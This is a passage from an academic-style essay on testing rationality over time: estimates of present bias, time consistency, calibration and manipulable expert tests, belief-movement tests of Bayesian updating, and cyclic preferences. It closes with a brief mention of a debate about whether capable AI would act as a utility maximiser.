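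However, the theorem only requires the explanation to be possible, even if it is implausible. If a person craves the healthy snack with probability f and otherwise prefers the unhealthy one by 1 unit, she plans the healthy one only if her craving is stronger than (1 − f)/f units. If f is 20%, the craving has to be more than 4 times as strong as her usual preference, which is believable. If f is 1%, it has to be more than 99 times as strong. A person who followed through on only one in a hundred of her healthy plans would pass the formal test, but an observer would have good reason to doubt that such strong cravings explained her plans.

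### One set of choices, many values of β

Economists usually want to know how large present bias is, as well as whether it exists. Strack and Taubinsky show how much an estimate of its size depends on assumptions about what people learn. In their example, based on experiments in which people schedule tedious work, a person divides one unit of effort between two dates. In advance, she plans to do half on the first date. When that date comes, she does 45% on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The burden of doing a share x of the work is xᵞ multiplied by a number for how hard she finds work on that date. A higher γ means the burden rises more steeply as she does more at once.

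The table gives the value of β that fits these choices exactly under various assumptions about what she learns on the day itself.

| What she learns on the day | β if γ = 2 | β if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| How hard work is today and will be later, the two being unrelated | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Only how hard it will be later | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Only how hard it is today | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| How hard it is today, which fades by the later date | 0.56 | 0.15 |
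| How hard it is today, which grows by the later date | 1.53 | 8.17 |

A β of 0.15 would mean she cares almost seven times as much about effort today as about effort later, while a β of 8.17 would mean she cares far more about the future than the present. Studies of this kind usually make the assumption in the first row, which gives an estimate in the middle of the range.

A supplement in which Strack and Taubinsky derive these figures shows where the differences come from. Let m be the average of log(x/(1 − x)), where x is the share she does today, and v its variance. Here m is about −0.2 and v about 0.25. In the first row, log β = (γ − 1)m. If she learns only how hard work is today, the formula becomes

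log β = (γ − 1)m − ½(γ − 1)²v

With γ = 2, this gives −0.2 − 0.125 = −0.325, so β is 0.72. The extra term arises because the example assumes that work is very hard on occasional days. Those days raise the average cost on which she bases her plan, so a typical day is easier than average. Without present bias, she would typically do more than half of the work today. She does less, so her present bias must be stronger. If she learns only about the later date, the extra term is positive, because that date also usually turns out easier than average, which gives her a good reason to leave more work until then.

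Strack and Taubinsky treat these assumptions as equally plausible, but some seem more plausible than others. Someone who is tired today has usually recovered somewhat by next week, and their formula then gives a β of at most 0.72 when γ is 2, however quickly the tiredness fades. β can exceed 1 only if she learns mostly about the later date, or if a bad day today means an even worse one to come. Either can happen, for example if her manager announces a holiday or she feels the first signs of flu. But if an experimenter can show that most of the news concerned the day itself and that its effects soon passed, the data point to present bias.

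How much people learn between the two choices also matters. If present bias were a stable trait and nothing else affected revisions, each person would revise by the same amount every time. In an experiment on food choice that Strack and Taubinsky discuss, stable differences between people explained only 4% to 11% of the variation in revisions. In the experiment behind the effort example, they explained at most 2%. Strack and Taubinsky infer that taste shocks and other new information probably play a large part. But people also answer the same question differently within an hour, so some of this variation must be ordinary choice error.

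### Putting a price on the options

The difficulty comes from observing which option people prefer but not by how much. Strack and Taubinsky show that an experimenter can solve this by having people value the options in units of something whose worth to them does not change between the plan and the choice.

Suppose that a week ahead, a woman would pay $1 to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, there is an 80% chance that she would pay $1 to get the unhealthy snack and a 20% chance that she would pay $5 to get the healthy one. On average, the healthy snack is then worth 0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20 more to her. If she were time-consistent, she would also have been willing to pay $0.20 in advance. Her cravings cannot explain the 80-cent drop, because the average already includes them.

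The same approach can measure β. Suppose someone is willing to do a tedious task next week for £8, but when the day comes she asks for £10 on average. In both cases the money arrives after the day of the task. When she plans, the work and the pay both lie in the future, so present bias discounts both equally and does not affect how much she asks for. On the day, it discounts only the pay, so she asks for 1/β times as much, and β is 8/10 = 0.8. If she asks for £20 on an exhausting day, the full amount enters the average, whereas a simple refusal would not show how exhausted she was.

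This works only if an extra pound is worth the same to her in advance as on the day, however hungry or tired she is. That assumption is reasonable for small sums paid well after the task, but not for large sums paid soon, because an unexpected bill can make money more valuable. Work due in a year could serve as the measure instead of money, since a person seldom learns much in one week about how busy she will be in a year.

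*Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-day experiment that used this idea. Participants chose how many transcription jobs to do at various wages, for the same day or a later one, and received all their pay on the third day. They took on about 14% more tasks for a future day than for the same day. Estimates of β ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 for effort, and from 0.95 to 1.09 for money, where they did not differ significantly from 1. People had little time to learn about the value of a few pounds, so this is better evidence of present bias than the snack experiment. However, the main analysis covers the 80 people left after Cerrone and colleagues excluded those whose choices most often broke basic rules, such as doing more work for a higher wage.

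The results for individuals were much less clear. Only 47 of the 80 participants had estimates in the direction of present bias over effort. If each estimate had been equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 15% of the time. The experiment therefore supports present bias on average but does not identify which participants have it.

### Separating three properties of choices over time

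Researchers often test for present bias in a single session by asking about payments at different dates. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) quotes the psychologist George Ainslie's observation that most adults would rather have $50 now than $100 in two years, but almost nobody prefers $50 in four years to $100 in six. People who answer this way seem to have a plan they would break, since after four years the second choice becomes the first. But they answered both questions on the same day, so they have not yet broken it.

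*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) separates three properties that such tests tend not to distinguish. The properties can be illustrated with a choice between $100 and a larger sum a week later.

- Stationarity: on any one day, her choice does not depend on how far away the two payments are, as long as they remain a week apart.
- Time invariance: she makes the same choice between money now and money in a week, whatever the date on which she is asked.
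- Time consistency: she ranks the payments due on two particular dates the same way whenever she is asked.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. For example, suppose a person's preferences are stationary and time-invariant, and today she prefers waiting for a payment in week 5 to taking one in week 4. By stationarity, she would also prefer waiting for the payment next week to taking the other one today. By time invariance, she will make the same choice in week 4, when the options are payment that week or the next, so she keeps to her plan. A test in a single session can only check stationarity. To conclude from it that someone is time-inconsistent, the researcher has to assume time invariance.

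Halevy tested stationarity, time invariance and time consistency with economics students at the University of British Columbia. The students attended weekly tutorials, so collecting a later payment required no extra trip. At the start, each student gave the smallest sum she would accept in a week instead of $100 that day, and the smallest sum she would accept in week 5 instead of $100 in week 4. In week 4, she gave the smallest sum she would accept a week later instead of $100 immediately. Stationarity means that the first two sums are equal, time invariance that the first and third are equal, and time consistency that the second and third are equal.

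In the main experiment, a coin toss decided whether a student's earlier or later choice about weeks 4 and 5 would count. In a second experiment, the gap was five weeks, students were not told that they would face the choice again, and payment always followed the later choice. The table gives the results for the $100 choices.

| Properties satisfied | Main experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
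|---|---|---|
| All three | 35% | 37% |
| Only time invariance | 10% | 10% |
| Only stationarity | 21% | 20% |
| Only time consistency | 13% | 5% |
| None | 21% | 27% |

When sums had to be exactly equal, 48% of students in the main experiment and 42% in the second were time-consistent, having either all three properties or only time consistency. If sums that differ by no more than $1 count as equal, the shares rise to 60% and 56%, so small slips could account for some of the apparent inconsistency.

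The β model predicts that a student will be less patient when the earlier payment is immediate, and equally so at both dates. Only three of the 117 students in the main experiment and five of the 59 in the second fitted this pattern exactly. Students who seemed perfectly stationary in the first session but changed their minds later were more common. A single-session test would have missed them, and would have wrongly classified as inconsistent the students who were not stationary but kept to their choices. Halevy suggests that some of this second group at first did not trust the experimenter to pay, but would be willing to wait another week if the money was still available in week 4.

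Students who changed their minds may have learned something. In the main experiment, 25 students took every immediate payment offered in at least one session, perhaps because they were short of cash. They included 18 of the 37 students who became less patient when the payment was due. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) supports this explanation with panel data collected before an Italian earthquake. People's stated patience was more strongly related to their current income than to their future income, and it changed as their own income did. Someone whose rent has just gone up has good reason to want $100 immediately. Halevy's definition counts her as inconsistent because her ranking of the two payments has changed, but the definition that allows for new information does not.

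### Does the direction of the changes matter?

If people change their plans because of random news, one might expect them to switch towards temptation about as often as away from it. *Time Preferences*, a set of Columbia University lecture notes, objects that changes such as fancying a burger today but a salad next week should be random, yet in many studies most people change in the same direction. The notes cite an experiment in which 60% of thirsty people chose juice now over twice as much in five minutes. When both options were 20 minutes further away, only 30% chose the smaller, earlier amount.

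The juice experiment, though, compares different delays rather than a plan with a later choice. A thirsty person may expect to be less thirsty in 20 minutes, and nobody checked whether she would stick to her answer. The snack example also shows that random news need not cause equal numbers of people to switch each way. The numbers are equal only if the strong and weak preferences on each side balance out.

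Many participants in Casari and Dragone's experiment changed their plans for reasons other than temptation. They had to listen to 20 minutes of annoying noise immediately, in two weeks or in four weeks. Someone who is merely impatient or present-biased would always want to put the noise off for as long as possible, so temptation alone could not make her change her plan. About two thirds of participants initially wanted to get the noise over with immediately, which neither ordinary discounting nor present bias explains. Some were also willing to pay for the right to revise their plans later, as one would expect of people who thought they might learn something.

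The objection still has some force, and Strack and Taubinsky accept part of it. They doubt that coincidence or selective publication explains why most studies find shifts towards immediate gratification, and they think these findings justify cautiously revising one's beliefs. Suppose that without present bias each study was equally likely to show a shift towards gratification or away from it, and that with present bias each had a 90% chance of showing a shift towards it. If nine out of ten studies showed that shift, the likelihood ratio in favour of present bias would be about 40. That ratio would be too high if the studies shared a feature unrelated to present bias that produced the same shift, such as rare but strong cravings for healthy food. But a similar explanation would have to hold separately for snacks, films and tedious work, and there is no general reason to expect new information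 always to favour the more tempting option.

This makes it more likely that present bias is common, but it is much weaker evidence about any one person who changes her plan. Researchers have therefore looked for people who want to restrict their own future choices. As *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, a person who foresees her own present bias may lock away her savings so that she can't spend them. A time-consistent person has no such reason to give up options. However, Strack and Taubinsky warn that some people accept offers to restrict their choices by mistake, while some present-biased people refuse them to stay flexible. They also show that combining these decisions with data on broken plans is still not enough to identify β.

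A more direct remedy is to ask people in advance what they would do in each situation that might arise. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues used brokerage records and a series of experiments to compare such plans with what people later did. People planned to keep taking risks after gains and to stop after losses, but they tended to stop earlier than planned after gains and carry on after losses. Learning that they had lost money does not explain this, because they had already planned what to do after a loss. They may still have learned how a loss feels, but anyone who attributes the change to new information has to identify something like this that the plans left out. More people were willing to take the risk when Heimer and colleagues offered to hold them to their plans, which suggests that some expected to break their plans and did not want to.

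## Changing probabilities and long records of forecasts and results

Someone may also reverse a choice because the odds have changed, even though she wants the same things as before. An observer might judge how well she handled the odds by how her choices turned out, but the result of a single decision can be misleading. *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013) quotes an example from the philosopher Martin Peterson. In 1700, King Carl of Sweden and his 8,000 troops attacked a Russian army about ten times as large. Most historians consider the attack irrational, because it was almost certain to fail. But an unexpected blizzard blinded the Russians, and the Swedes won.

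Peterson calls a decision right if its actual outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative, and rational if the agent did what she had most reason to do at the time. Carl's attack was right but not rational. Insuring a house that never burns down is rational but not right, because the owner would have been richer without the policy.

A victory is still some evidence that the decision to attack was sensible. If sensible attacks succeed 70% of the time and reckless ones 10%, a victory is seven times as probable after a sensible attack. Someone who knew only that the Swedes had won could reasonably guess that Carl had chosen well. But anyone who knows the size of the armies and what Carl could have foreseen about the weather can judge the decision directly, and the result then adds no further evidence.

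### The agent's probabilities and the world's

"The odds have changed" can refer to an agent's own probabilities or to the world's. An agent's probabilities are her degrees of belief, which change when she learns something. The world's probabilities are the rates at which things happen. Either can change without the other. If the ice-cream vendor replaces his faulty freezer, his cones become safer whether or not the passer-by hears about it. If she reads an old inspection report, she may become more worried even though the freezer hasn't changed.

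Only her own probabilities matter in judging whether she chose rationally. If the vendor has replaced the freezer and she has no way of knowing, she misses a safe ice cream by refusing a cone but makes no mistake in reasoning. The new freezer also doesn't make a reversal rational if she didn't know about it. An observer who explains her change of mind by a change in the world must also show that she had noticed that change.

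*Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) studies agents who share the same beliefs and learn over time. Whenever its model can explain a record of their choices, it can also do so assuming that the state of the world never changes, so their choices alone can't show whether the world changed or they only learned more about it.

### How many results are enough?

Luck matters less over many decisions, so a long record of results should be more informative than one battle. Suppose an investor predicts every week whether a share will rise or fall. A guesser is right half the time. To tell a success rate of 55% from one of 50%, with a 5% risk of wrongly finding a difference and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, the observer needs about

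n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 785

predictions. The first two numbers are how many standard errors the two requirements call for, 0.25 is the variance of a single result when the success rate is 50%, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. At one prediction a week, this takes 15 years.

The investor's skill and the market may both change in that time. Suppose her true success rate falls by 0.01 percentage points with each prediction, which nobody would notice from one month to the next. Over 785 predictions it falls by 7.85 points, more than the 5-point advantage the observer is trying to detect. She could start at 59%, end at about 51% and still average 55% over the whole record, although she is now barely better than a guesser.

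An observer who wants her current success rate should therefore ignore the oldest results. If he counts only the last n predictions, his estimate has two sources of error. Luck gives it a variance of 0.25/n. It is also out of date, because the average of the last n results describes her as she was about n/2 predictions ago. If her rate drifts by d per prediction, this makes the estimate wrong by dn/2. The expected squared error is

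0.25/n + (dn/2)²

A larger n reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when 0.25/n² = d²n/2, which gives n³ = 0.5/d². Here d is 0.0001, so n is about 368. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

| Predictions counted | Error from luck | Error from drift | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 368 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 785 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
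| 2,000 | 1.1 | 10.0 | 10.1 |

Even with the best choice of n, the typical error is almost two thirds of the 5-point advantage, and collecting more results does not reduce it. These figures are only an illustration, since a real success rate doesn't drift at a steady pace that the observer knows in advance.

More frequent predictions would reduce the error. If the investor made 20 a week and her skill changed just as fast from year to year, the drift per prediction would be a twentieth as large. The best record would then contain about 2,700 predictions from the last two and a half years, instead of 368 from the last seven, and the typical error would fall to 1.2 points. This assumes that the predictions succeed or fail independently. Twenty predictions about similar shares in the same week may all fail together, in which case they provide little more information than a single prediction.

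### Calibration

A forecaster who states probabilities gives the observer more to test than one who only predicts "up" or "down". The usual test is calibration, which Dawid defines in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains in the long run on 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain. Dawid cites evidence that experienced weather forecasters are on the whole well calibrated.

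He also proved that a coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, has to expect that she will be well calibrated. The theorem assumes that she makes a forecast each day and learns the result before making the next one. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose a rule for picking out days to check, using only what she knows before each of those days. The rule might pick all the days for which she announces about 30%, or all the days that follow a wet one.
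2. Record a result of 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. By her own probabilities, the expected difference between the result and her forecast is zero on every day the rule picks.
3. The differences therefore have no tendency to add up in either direction. If the rule goes on picking days for ever, she has to be certain that their average will shrink to zero, so that the share of wet days matches her average forecast.

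Dawid thought that this result damaged the theory of coherence. Coherence requires a forecaster to be surer of her own calibration than any sensible forecaster would be. Suppose that every day a forecaster names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to fall above or below, and that over several years the maximum is above it 80% of the time. Most people would conclude that she guesses too low. If she is coherent, she has to attribute the whole run to chance, because her latest forecast already takes those results into account and she still gives the maximum a probability of one half of falling above it. She also cannot decide that her forecasts of 30% really mean 20%, because she would then have two probabilities for the same event on the same information.

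The result is less strange if she allowed for many possible patterns from the start. Dawid's example is a forecaster who thinks the probability of rain is the same every day but unknown, with all values equally likely. After r wet days out of n, she announces a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) for rain the next day. Her forecasts already take her past results into account, so she has nothing left to correct. But nobody can allow for every pattern. Oakes (1985) showed that for any fixed way of turning past weather into a forecast, there is a possible pattern of weather for which it gives the wrong probabilities, such as one in which the chance of rain is 80% whenever she announces 30%.

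Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, point out that a coherent person who doesn't learn each result as she goes expects to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if she regards them as independent. Suppose a forecaster gives one party a 70% chance in each of 100 districts before any of them has reported. If she suspects that the same polling error affects them all, she expects the party to win nearly every district or far fewer than 70. In either case her forecasts will look badly calibrated, even though she has done nothing wrong.

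A poorly calibrated record therefore shows that a forecaster's probabilities did not match the world, which can happen to a rational person with a bad theory of the weather. A well-calibrated record can also show very little. As Dawid notes, someone who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated. If it rains on 30% of all days but on 60% of days that follow a wet one, an observer can find the error in her forecasts by checking only the days that follow a wet one. But he has to think of that check and have enough of those days to carry it out.

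### Passing the test without knowing anything

A forecaster who knows how the observer will test her can do better than announce a constant. *Calibeating* describes a "classic and surprising" result that Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published in 1998. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee that she will be calibrated, whatever the weather does, by choosing her forecasts partly at random.

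In one simple method, she announces only round figures (0%, 10% and so on up to 100%) and keeps a tally for each. Each time she announces 40%, she adds 0.6 to the tally for 40% if it rains and subtracts 0.4 if it doesn't. A positive tally means that it has rained more often than she announced. The tally for 0% can never be negative, and the tally for 100% can never be positive. If some tally is exactly zero, she announces that figure. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring figures where the lower has a positive tally and the higher has a negative one.

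Suppose the tally is +6 for 40% and −3 for 50%. She then announces 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, so the figure with the larger tally comes up less often. If it rains, announcing 40% makes its tally worse, while announcing 50% makes its tally better. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. With these probabilities, the expected harm and benefit almost cancel whether or not it rains. The tallies therefore grow slowly compared with the number of days, and she can make the remaining mismatch as small as she likes by using finer steps. Randomising also protects her against the kind of weather Oakes described, as long as the weather cannot depend on a random draw she has not yet made.

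The problem also affects many tests other than calibration. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, surveys results about tests that a forecaster will pass if they know the true probabilities and report them. Someone who knows only the test can also pass many of these. Suppose the forecaster plays a game against Nature, in which Nature picks how the weather behaves and the forecaster tries to pass. If Nature had to reveal its choice first, the forecaster could pass by reporting the true probabilities. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that, under fairly general conditions, the order of moves makes no difference when both sides can randomise. The forecaster must therefore have some random strategy that is likely to pass whatever Nature picks. This argument applies to any test with a fixed deadline for its verdict.

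There are some tests that an ignorant forecaster can't pass. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that any such test has to use her predictions about situations that have not yet arisen. For example, she might have to state on Monday what she would forecast for Wednesday if Tuesday were wet, and what she would forecast if it were dry. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that she can't pass and that is also unlikely to reject the true probabilities. But an ignorant forecaster can pass any test with a fixed deadline, so a test she can't pass has to leave its deadline open, and over a long enough period the forecaster herself may change.

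An observer can also compare several forecasters, checking whether one is calibrated on the days when another announces 10%, and again on the days when the other announces 50%. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass this test whatever the others announce, and an ignorant forecaster tested alongside her will fail it for almost every way the weather could behave.

Calibration can still be useful for assessing a forecaster who has no reason to cheat or doesn't know how the observer will judge her. But the results show that a calibrated record doesn't prove knowledge when the forecaster's job depends on passing the test.

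### Beliefs that move too much

Calibration compares beliefs with results. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compare a person's beliefs with one another, and their test can detect bad reasoning even if the observer doesn't know what information she received. It applies to Bayesians, who respond to evidence by replacing each probability with its earlier value conditional on that evidence. (Whether rationality requires this is a separate question.)

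Suppose a voter reports her probability that a candidate will win, and updates it as the campaign goes on. Write πₜ for her probability at time t. The test uses two quantities:

- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in her probability, Σ(πₜ₊₁ − πₜ)².
- Uncertainty is πₜ(1 − πₜ), which is 0.25 when she is at 50% and zero when she is certain.

A Bayesian's expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in her uncertainty. For a single step, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty simplifies to

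(2πₜ − 1)(πₜ − πₜ₊₁)

A Bayesian's expected future probability always equals her present one. If she expected tomorrow's news to raise her probability on average, she should have raised it already. The second bracket therefore has an expected value of zero, whatever has happened so far, and so does the whole expression.

Two coin tosses illustrate the equality. Before the first toss, the probability of two heads is 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero, and the total movement is 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, and the total movement is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. These two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 1/4 × 3/4.

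Now suppose the voter starts at 50% and makes twenty moves between 50% and 80%. Each move adds 0.3² = 0.09, so her total movement is 1.8. If she is rational, her expected movement is at most 0.25, because she can't lose more uncertainty than she began with. Since movement is never negative, the probability that it reaches 1.8 is at most 0.25/1.8, or about 14%.

This bound is very cautious. In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) prove that a Bayesian who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of moving by more than about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests the true cutoff is close to 1.31. A movement of 1.8 is significant by that cutoff.

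An observer who had decided beforehand to count swings between 50% and 80% could reach a much stronger conclusion. A Bayesian at 50% has at most a 5/8 chance of reaching 80%, because any higher chance would put her expected future probability above 50%. Once at 80%, she has at most a 2/5 chance of falling back to 50%. The probability of a round trip is therefore at most 1/4, and the probability of ten in a row is at most about one in a million.

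The test has an advantage over the earlier tests of stable preferences because only the question has to stay fixed. The voter can receive any amount of news between reports, and the campaign can be any length. It doesn't matter whether the candidate's prospects really changed or the voter only learned more about them, since both count as information about who will win. The equality also holds if the observer misses some of the voter's reports.

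### What the test detects and what it misses

To see which mistakes produce too much movement, Augenblick and Rabin describe beliefs by their odds, so that a probability of 20% is odds of 1/4. A Bayesian multiplies her old odds by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. The biased people in their model compute

new odds = (old odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

where α and β are both 1 for a Bayesian. The table gives the new belief of someone who starts at 20% and then sees evidence that points the right way 80% of the time.

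| | New belief if the evidence is unfavourable | New belief if it is favourable | Expected movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 6% | 50% | Equal to uncertainty reduction |
| Neglects earlier evidence (α = ½) | 11% | 67% | Too much |
| Overreacts to new evidence (β = 2) | 1.5% | 80% | Too much |
| Clings to an earlier view (α = 2) | 1.5% | 20% | Too little |
| Underreacts to new evidence (β = ½) | 11% | 33% | Too little |

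The most extreme case of neglecting earlier evidence is a person who bases each belief only on the latest item of news. Suppose she hears a new rumour every day about a fixed question, and each rumour is right 75% of the time. She announces 75% when the latest rumour is favourable and 25% when it is not. A calibration test would never detect her error, because she is perfectly calibrated: the answer is yes on 75% of the occasions when she announces 75%. But consecutive rumours disagree 37.5% of the time, and each disagreement moves her belief by 50 percentage points. After twenty rumours her expected movement is about 1.84, whereas a Bayesian's is at most 0.25, so the movement test detects her error quickly.

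Too little movement is harder to detect than too much. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe, and who has a 50% chance of getting through the campaign without one. If he makes none, a Bayesian's belief that he will win rises slightly every day, and its total movement is close to zero. This happens half the time, so an observer needs records on many different questions before concluding that someone changes her mind too slowly.

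Mild biases also take a lot of data to detect. In simulations with β = 1.2, a moderate overreaction, the test detected the bias 10% of the time with ten questions and 62% with a hundred. A common alternative, which checks whether each change in belief predicts the next one, detected it only 14% of the time with a hundred questions.

The test also needs a scale, which is fixed for probabilities because they lie between zero and one. For other quantities, the observer also has to know how uncertain the person is. Suppose a person reports only the profit she expects from a project, and her estimate jumps between 1 cent and 99 cents a hundred times. If the project might make or lose billions, a Bayesian could behave this way almost all the time, because each small movement would balance a tiny change in the chance of an enormous gain or loss.

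### Forecasters, baseball and betting

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of data. The first came from a tournament in which volunteers forecast world events between 2011 and 2014. The second came from FanGraphs, a website that estimates each baseball team's chance of winning after every play. The third came from Betfair, a betting exchange, and consisted of prices for bets placed during matches.

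| | Beliefs or prices | Events | Movement divided by uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer forecasters | 593,218 | 291 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs | 926,083 | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Betfair | 7,422,530 | 286,257 | 1.05 |

A Bayesian's ratio should be close to 1 in a large set of data. The volunteers' beliefs moved 20% too much. Careless reporting could produce some extra movement, but it could explain all of it only if people near 50% misreported their beliefs with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible.

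Excess movement was also a fairly stable trait. Among forecasters who reported more often than average, excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. A Bayesian's excess in one period should not predict her excess in the next. This is better evidence about individuals than most tests of preferences have provided, but the trait might be a lasting belief that news is more informative than it is, from which the forecasters reason correctly.

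FanGraphs' forecasts moved about 7% too little, and drift may be one reason. Its algorithm estimates a team's chances from how often teams won from similar positions over roughly the previous ten years. Suppose teams with a certain lead won 90% of the time over that period but always win now. The algorithm will give such a team a 90% chance and the team will then win, so the forecast's uncertainty will fall by 0.09 while its movement will be only 0.01. A shorter history would be more up to date but contain fewer similar games. The observer of the investor faced the same dilemma.

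Betfair's prices come close to the Bayesian benchmark, and the ratio falls to 1.01 when the smallest trades are excluded. But this is an average over matches in which prices overreact early and underreact later. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, similarly found that people made too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Someone who makes both mistakes can pass the test on average, so a ratio near 1 is only modest evidence of good reasoning.

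Brown and Chan's *How Much Can I Make?* (2025) reports a much larger excess in a nationally representative survey about wages. People's expectations moved by 518% of the reduction in their uncertainty, and simulations suggested that measurement error alone was unlikely to explain this. However, the equality holds only for beliefs about a fixed fact. If the wages that people could earn changed between surveys, some of the movement came from people adjusting their expectations to those changes.

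### How little Bayesian updating rules out

The equality between movement and uncertainty reduction holds under the person's own probabilities. Her actual record satisfies it on average only if she is also right about how often each kind of news arrives. Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, finds that almost nothing remains testable if she may be wrong about this.

Suppose everyone in a town gives the mayor a 50% chance of re-election, and a month later everyone gives her 80%. At the start, they might have thought there was a 3/8 chance of a scandal that would end her career, and a 5/8 chance that the month would pass quietly and leave her at 80%. Averaged over these two outcomes, their later belief would be 5/8 × 80% + 3/8 × 0% = 50%, which matches their starting belief. The month was quiet, and everyone updated perfectly. If they made a mistake, it was to overestimate the chance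 of a scandal.

Molavi shows that this kind of explanation is nearly always available. It works whenever the original belief is a mixture of the average later belief and some other belief, as the town's 50% is a mixture of 80% and zero. If there are finitely many possibilities and a person starts by giving each some probability, practically any later beliefs meet this condition. The condition does rule out some changes of belief when a quantity has no upper limit. For example, someone who at first thinks very large floods are extremely improbable cannot come to give them more weight by a factor that grows without limit as the floods get larger. If people are right about what news to expect, Molavi's condition becomes the familiar requirement that the average later belief equals the original one.

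The voter who swung twenty times between 50% and 80% can use the same defence. Each time she was at 50%, she may have thought there was a 3/8 chance of news that would make the candidate certain to lose. Each time she was at 80%, she may have thought there was a 3/5 chance of news that would make the candidate certain to win. Neither kind of news ever came, and given those expectations, every swing was correct.

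This defence is consistent but very hard to believe. Suppose she began with a 1% probability that her news was worthless and would keep pushing her back and forth. Each round trip is at least four times as probable if the news is worthless as if it is informative. After four round trips, the odds that it was worthless would have risen from 1:99 to at least 256:99, a probability of at least 72%, and she should have stopped paying much attention to it. She could have kept swinging for ten round trips only if she had initially given almost no probability to an explanation that would occur to most people.

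An observer can rule out such defences by finding out what people expect before the news arrives. An experimenter can control the evidence in a laboratory and explain how informative it is, while an observer elsewhere can ask people for their expectations. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes work by Bohren and Hauser, who include people's forecasts of their own future beliefs in the data and work out when those forecasts and the later beliefs are consistent with a Bayesian whose model may be mistaken. If the townspeople had said in advance that a scandal was very unlikely, they could not explain their jump from 50% to 80% by saying that no scandal had occurred.

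## Whether any record can be redescribed as consistent

A person whose beliefs change erratically can often defend her rationality by saying that her expectations were mistaken. If her choices form a cycle, she can more simply say that she changed her mind between them, even if they were only a second apart.

### A change of mind at the third choice

Adrian Piper (2008), in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, describes Cyril, who chooses among three options, two at a time. He picks F over G, then G over H, then H over F. These choices form a cycle if they all express one ranking. But Cyril's preferences may be time-indexed, meaning that each holds only at the moment he chooses. He may have ranked F above G and G above H for the first two choices, then reversed that order before the third. Each choice would then have matched his ranking at the time.

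An observer can interpret any cycle of three choices as consistent by assuming that the agent changed its mind once. Piper sees this as applying the principle of charity, by which we interpret people as consistent where we can. Since an observer can always do this, she concludes that no behaviour can violate transitivity, which makes the axiom empty. Block and Barnett raise the same problem in economics in *Transitivity and the Money Pump*.

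The problem would disappear if an observer could see a whole cycle in a single choice. Gustafsson once proposed offering the academic from the money pump all three posts at once, so that whichever she took, she would prefer another. In *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* (2014), Piper replies that a single choice shows only that she most prefers the post she takes. Here Piper assumes that preferences show up only in choices. If the academic had preferences before she chose, she could choose against them, but an observer who saw only that choice couldn't tell.

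The psychologist Ward Edwards dismissed the objection in 1954 as a "quibble". He argued that the theory of choice becomes empty unless experimenters assume that tastes stay constant during an experiment. Piper answers that if the theory needs that assumption, we should reject the theory rather than the objection.

Edwards was too quick, but a change of mind can be possible and still unlikely. Suppose Cyril goes round the same cycle ten times in a minute. A fixed ranking can explain any two consecutive choices but never three, so to explain all 30 choices by changes of mind, we have to assume he changed his mind at least 14 times, each time at the right moment to continue the cycle. A settled cyclic preference is a much better explanation, as it was for the recurring cycle of drinks.

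Some changes of mind are also implausible even if they happen only once. Piper describes Amos, who ranks being honest, entertaining and tactful in a cycle. People may easily switch between preferring apples and preferring pears, but it would be very strange for someone to switch from preferring honesty to preferring tact from one moment to the next.

Cyril's defender can avoid these coincidences by redescribing the options. Perhaps Cyril values F more when the alternative is G than when it is H. Then "F instead of G" and "F instead of H" are different outcomes for him, and he never changed his mind. This explanation fits all 30 choices.

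### World-states and world-histories

Such redescriptions became important in a debate about AI. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that agents who violate the axioms waste things they value, as the victim of a money pump does. He reasoned that strong enough optimisation should remove any waste that humans could easily foresee, so we should not expect to predict such violations in a very capable AI. Many readers inferred that advanced AI would look like a utility maximiser and pursue its goals relentlessly.

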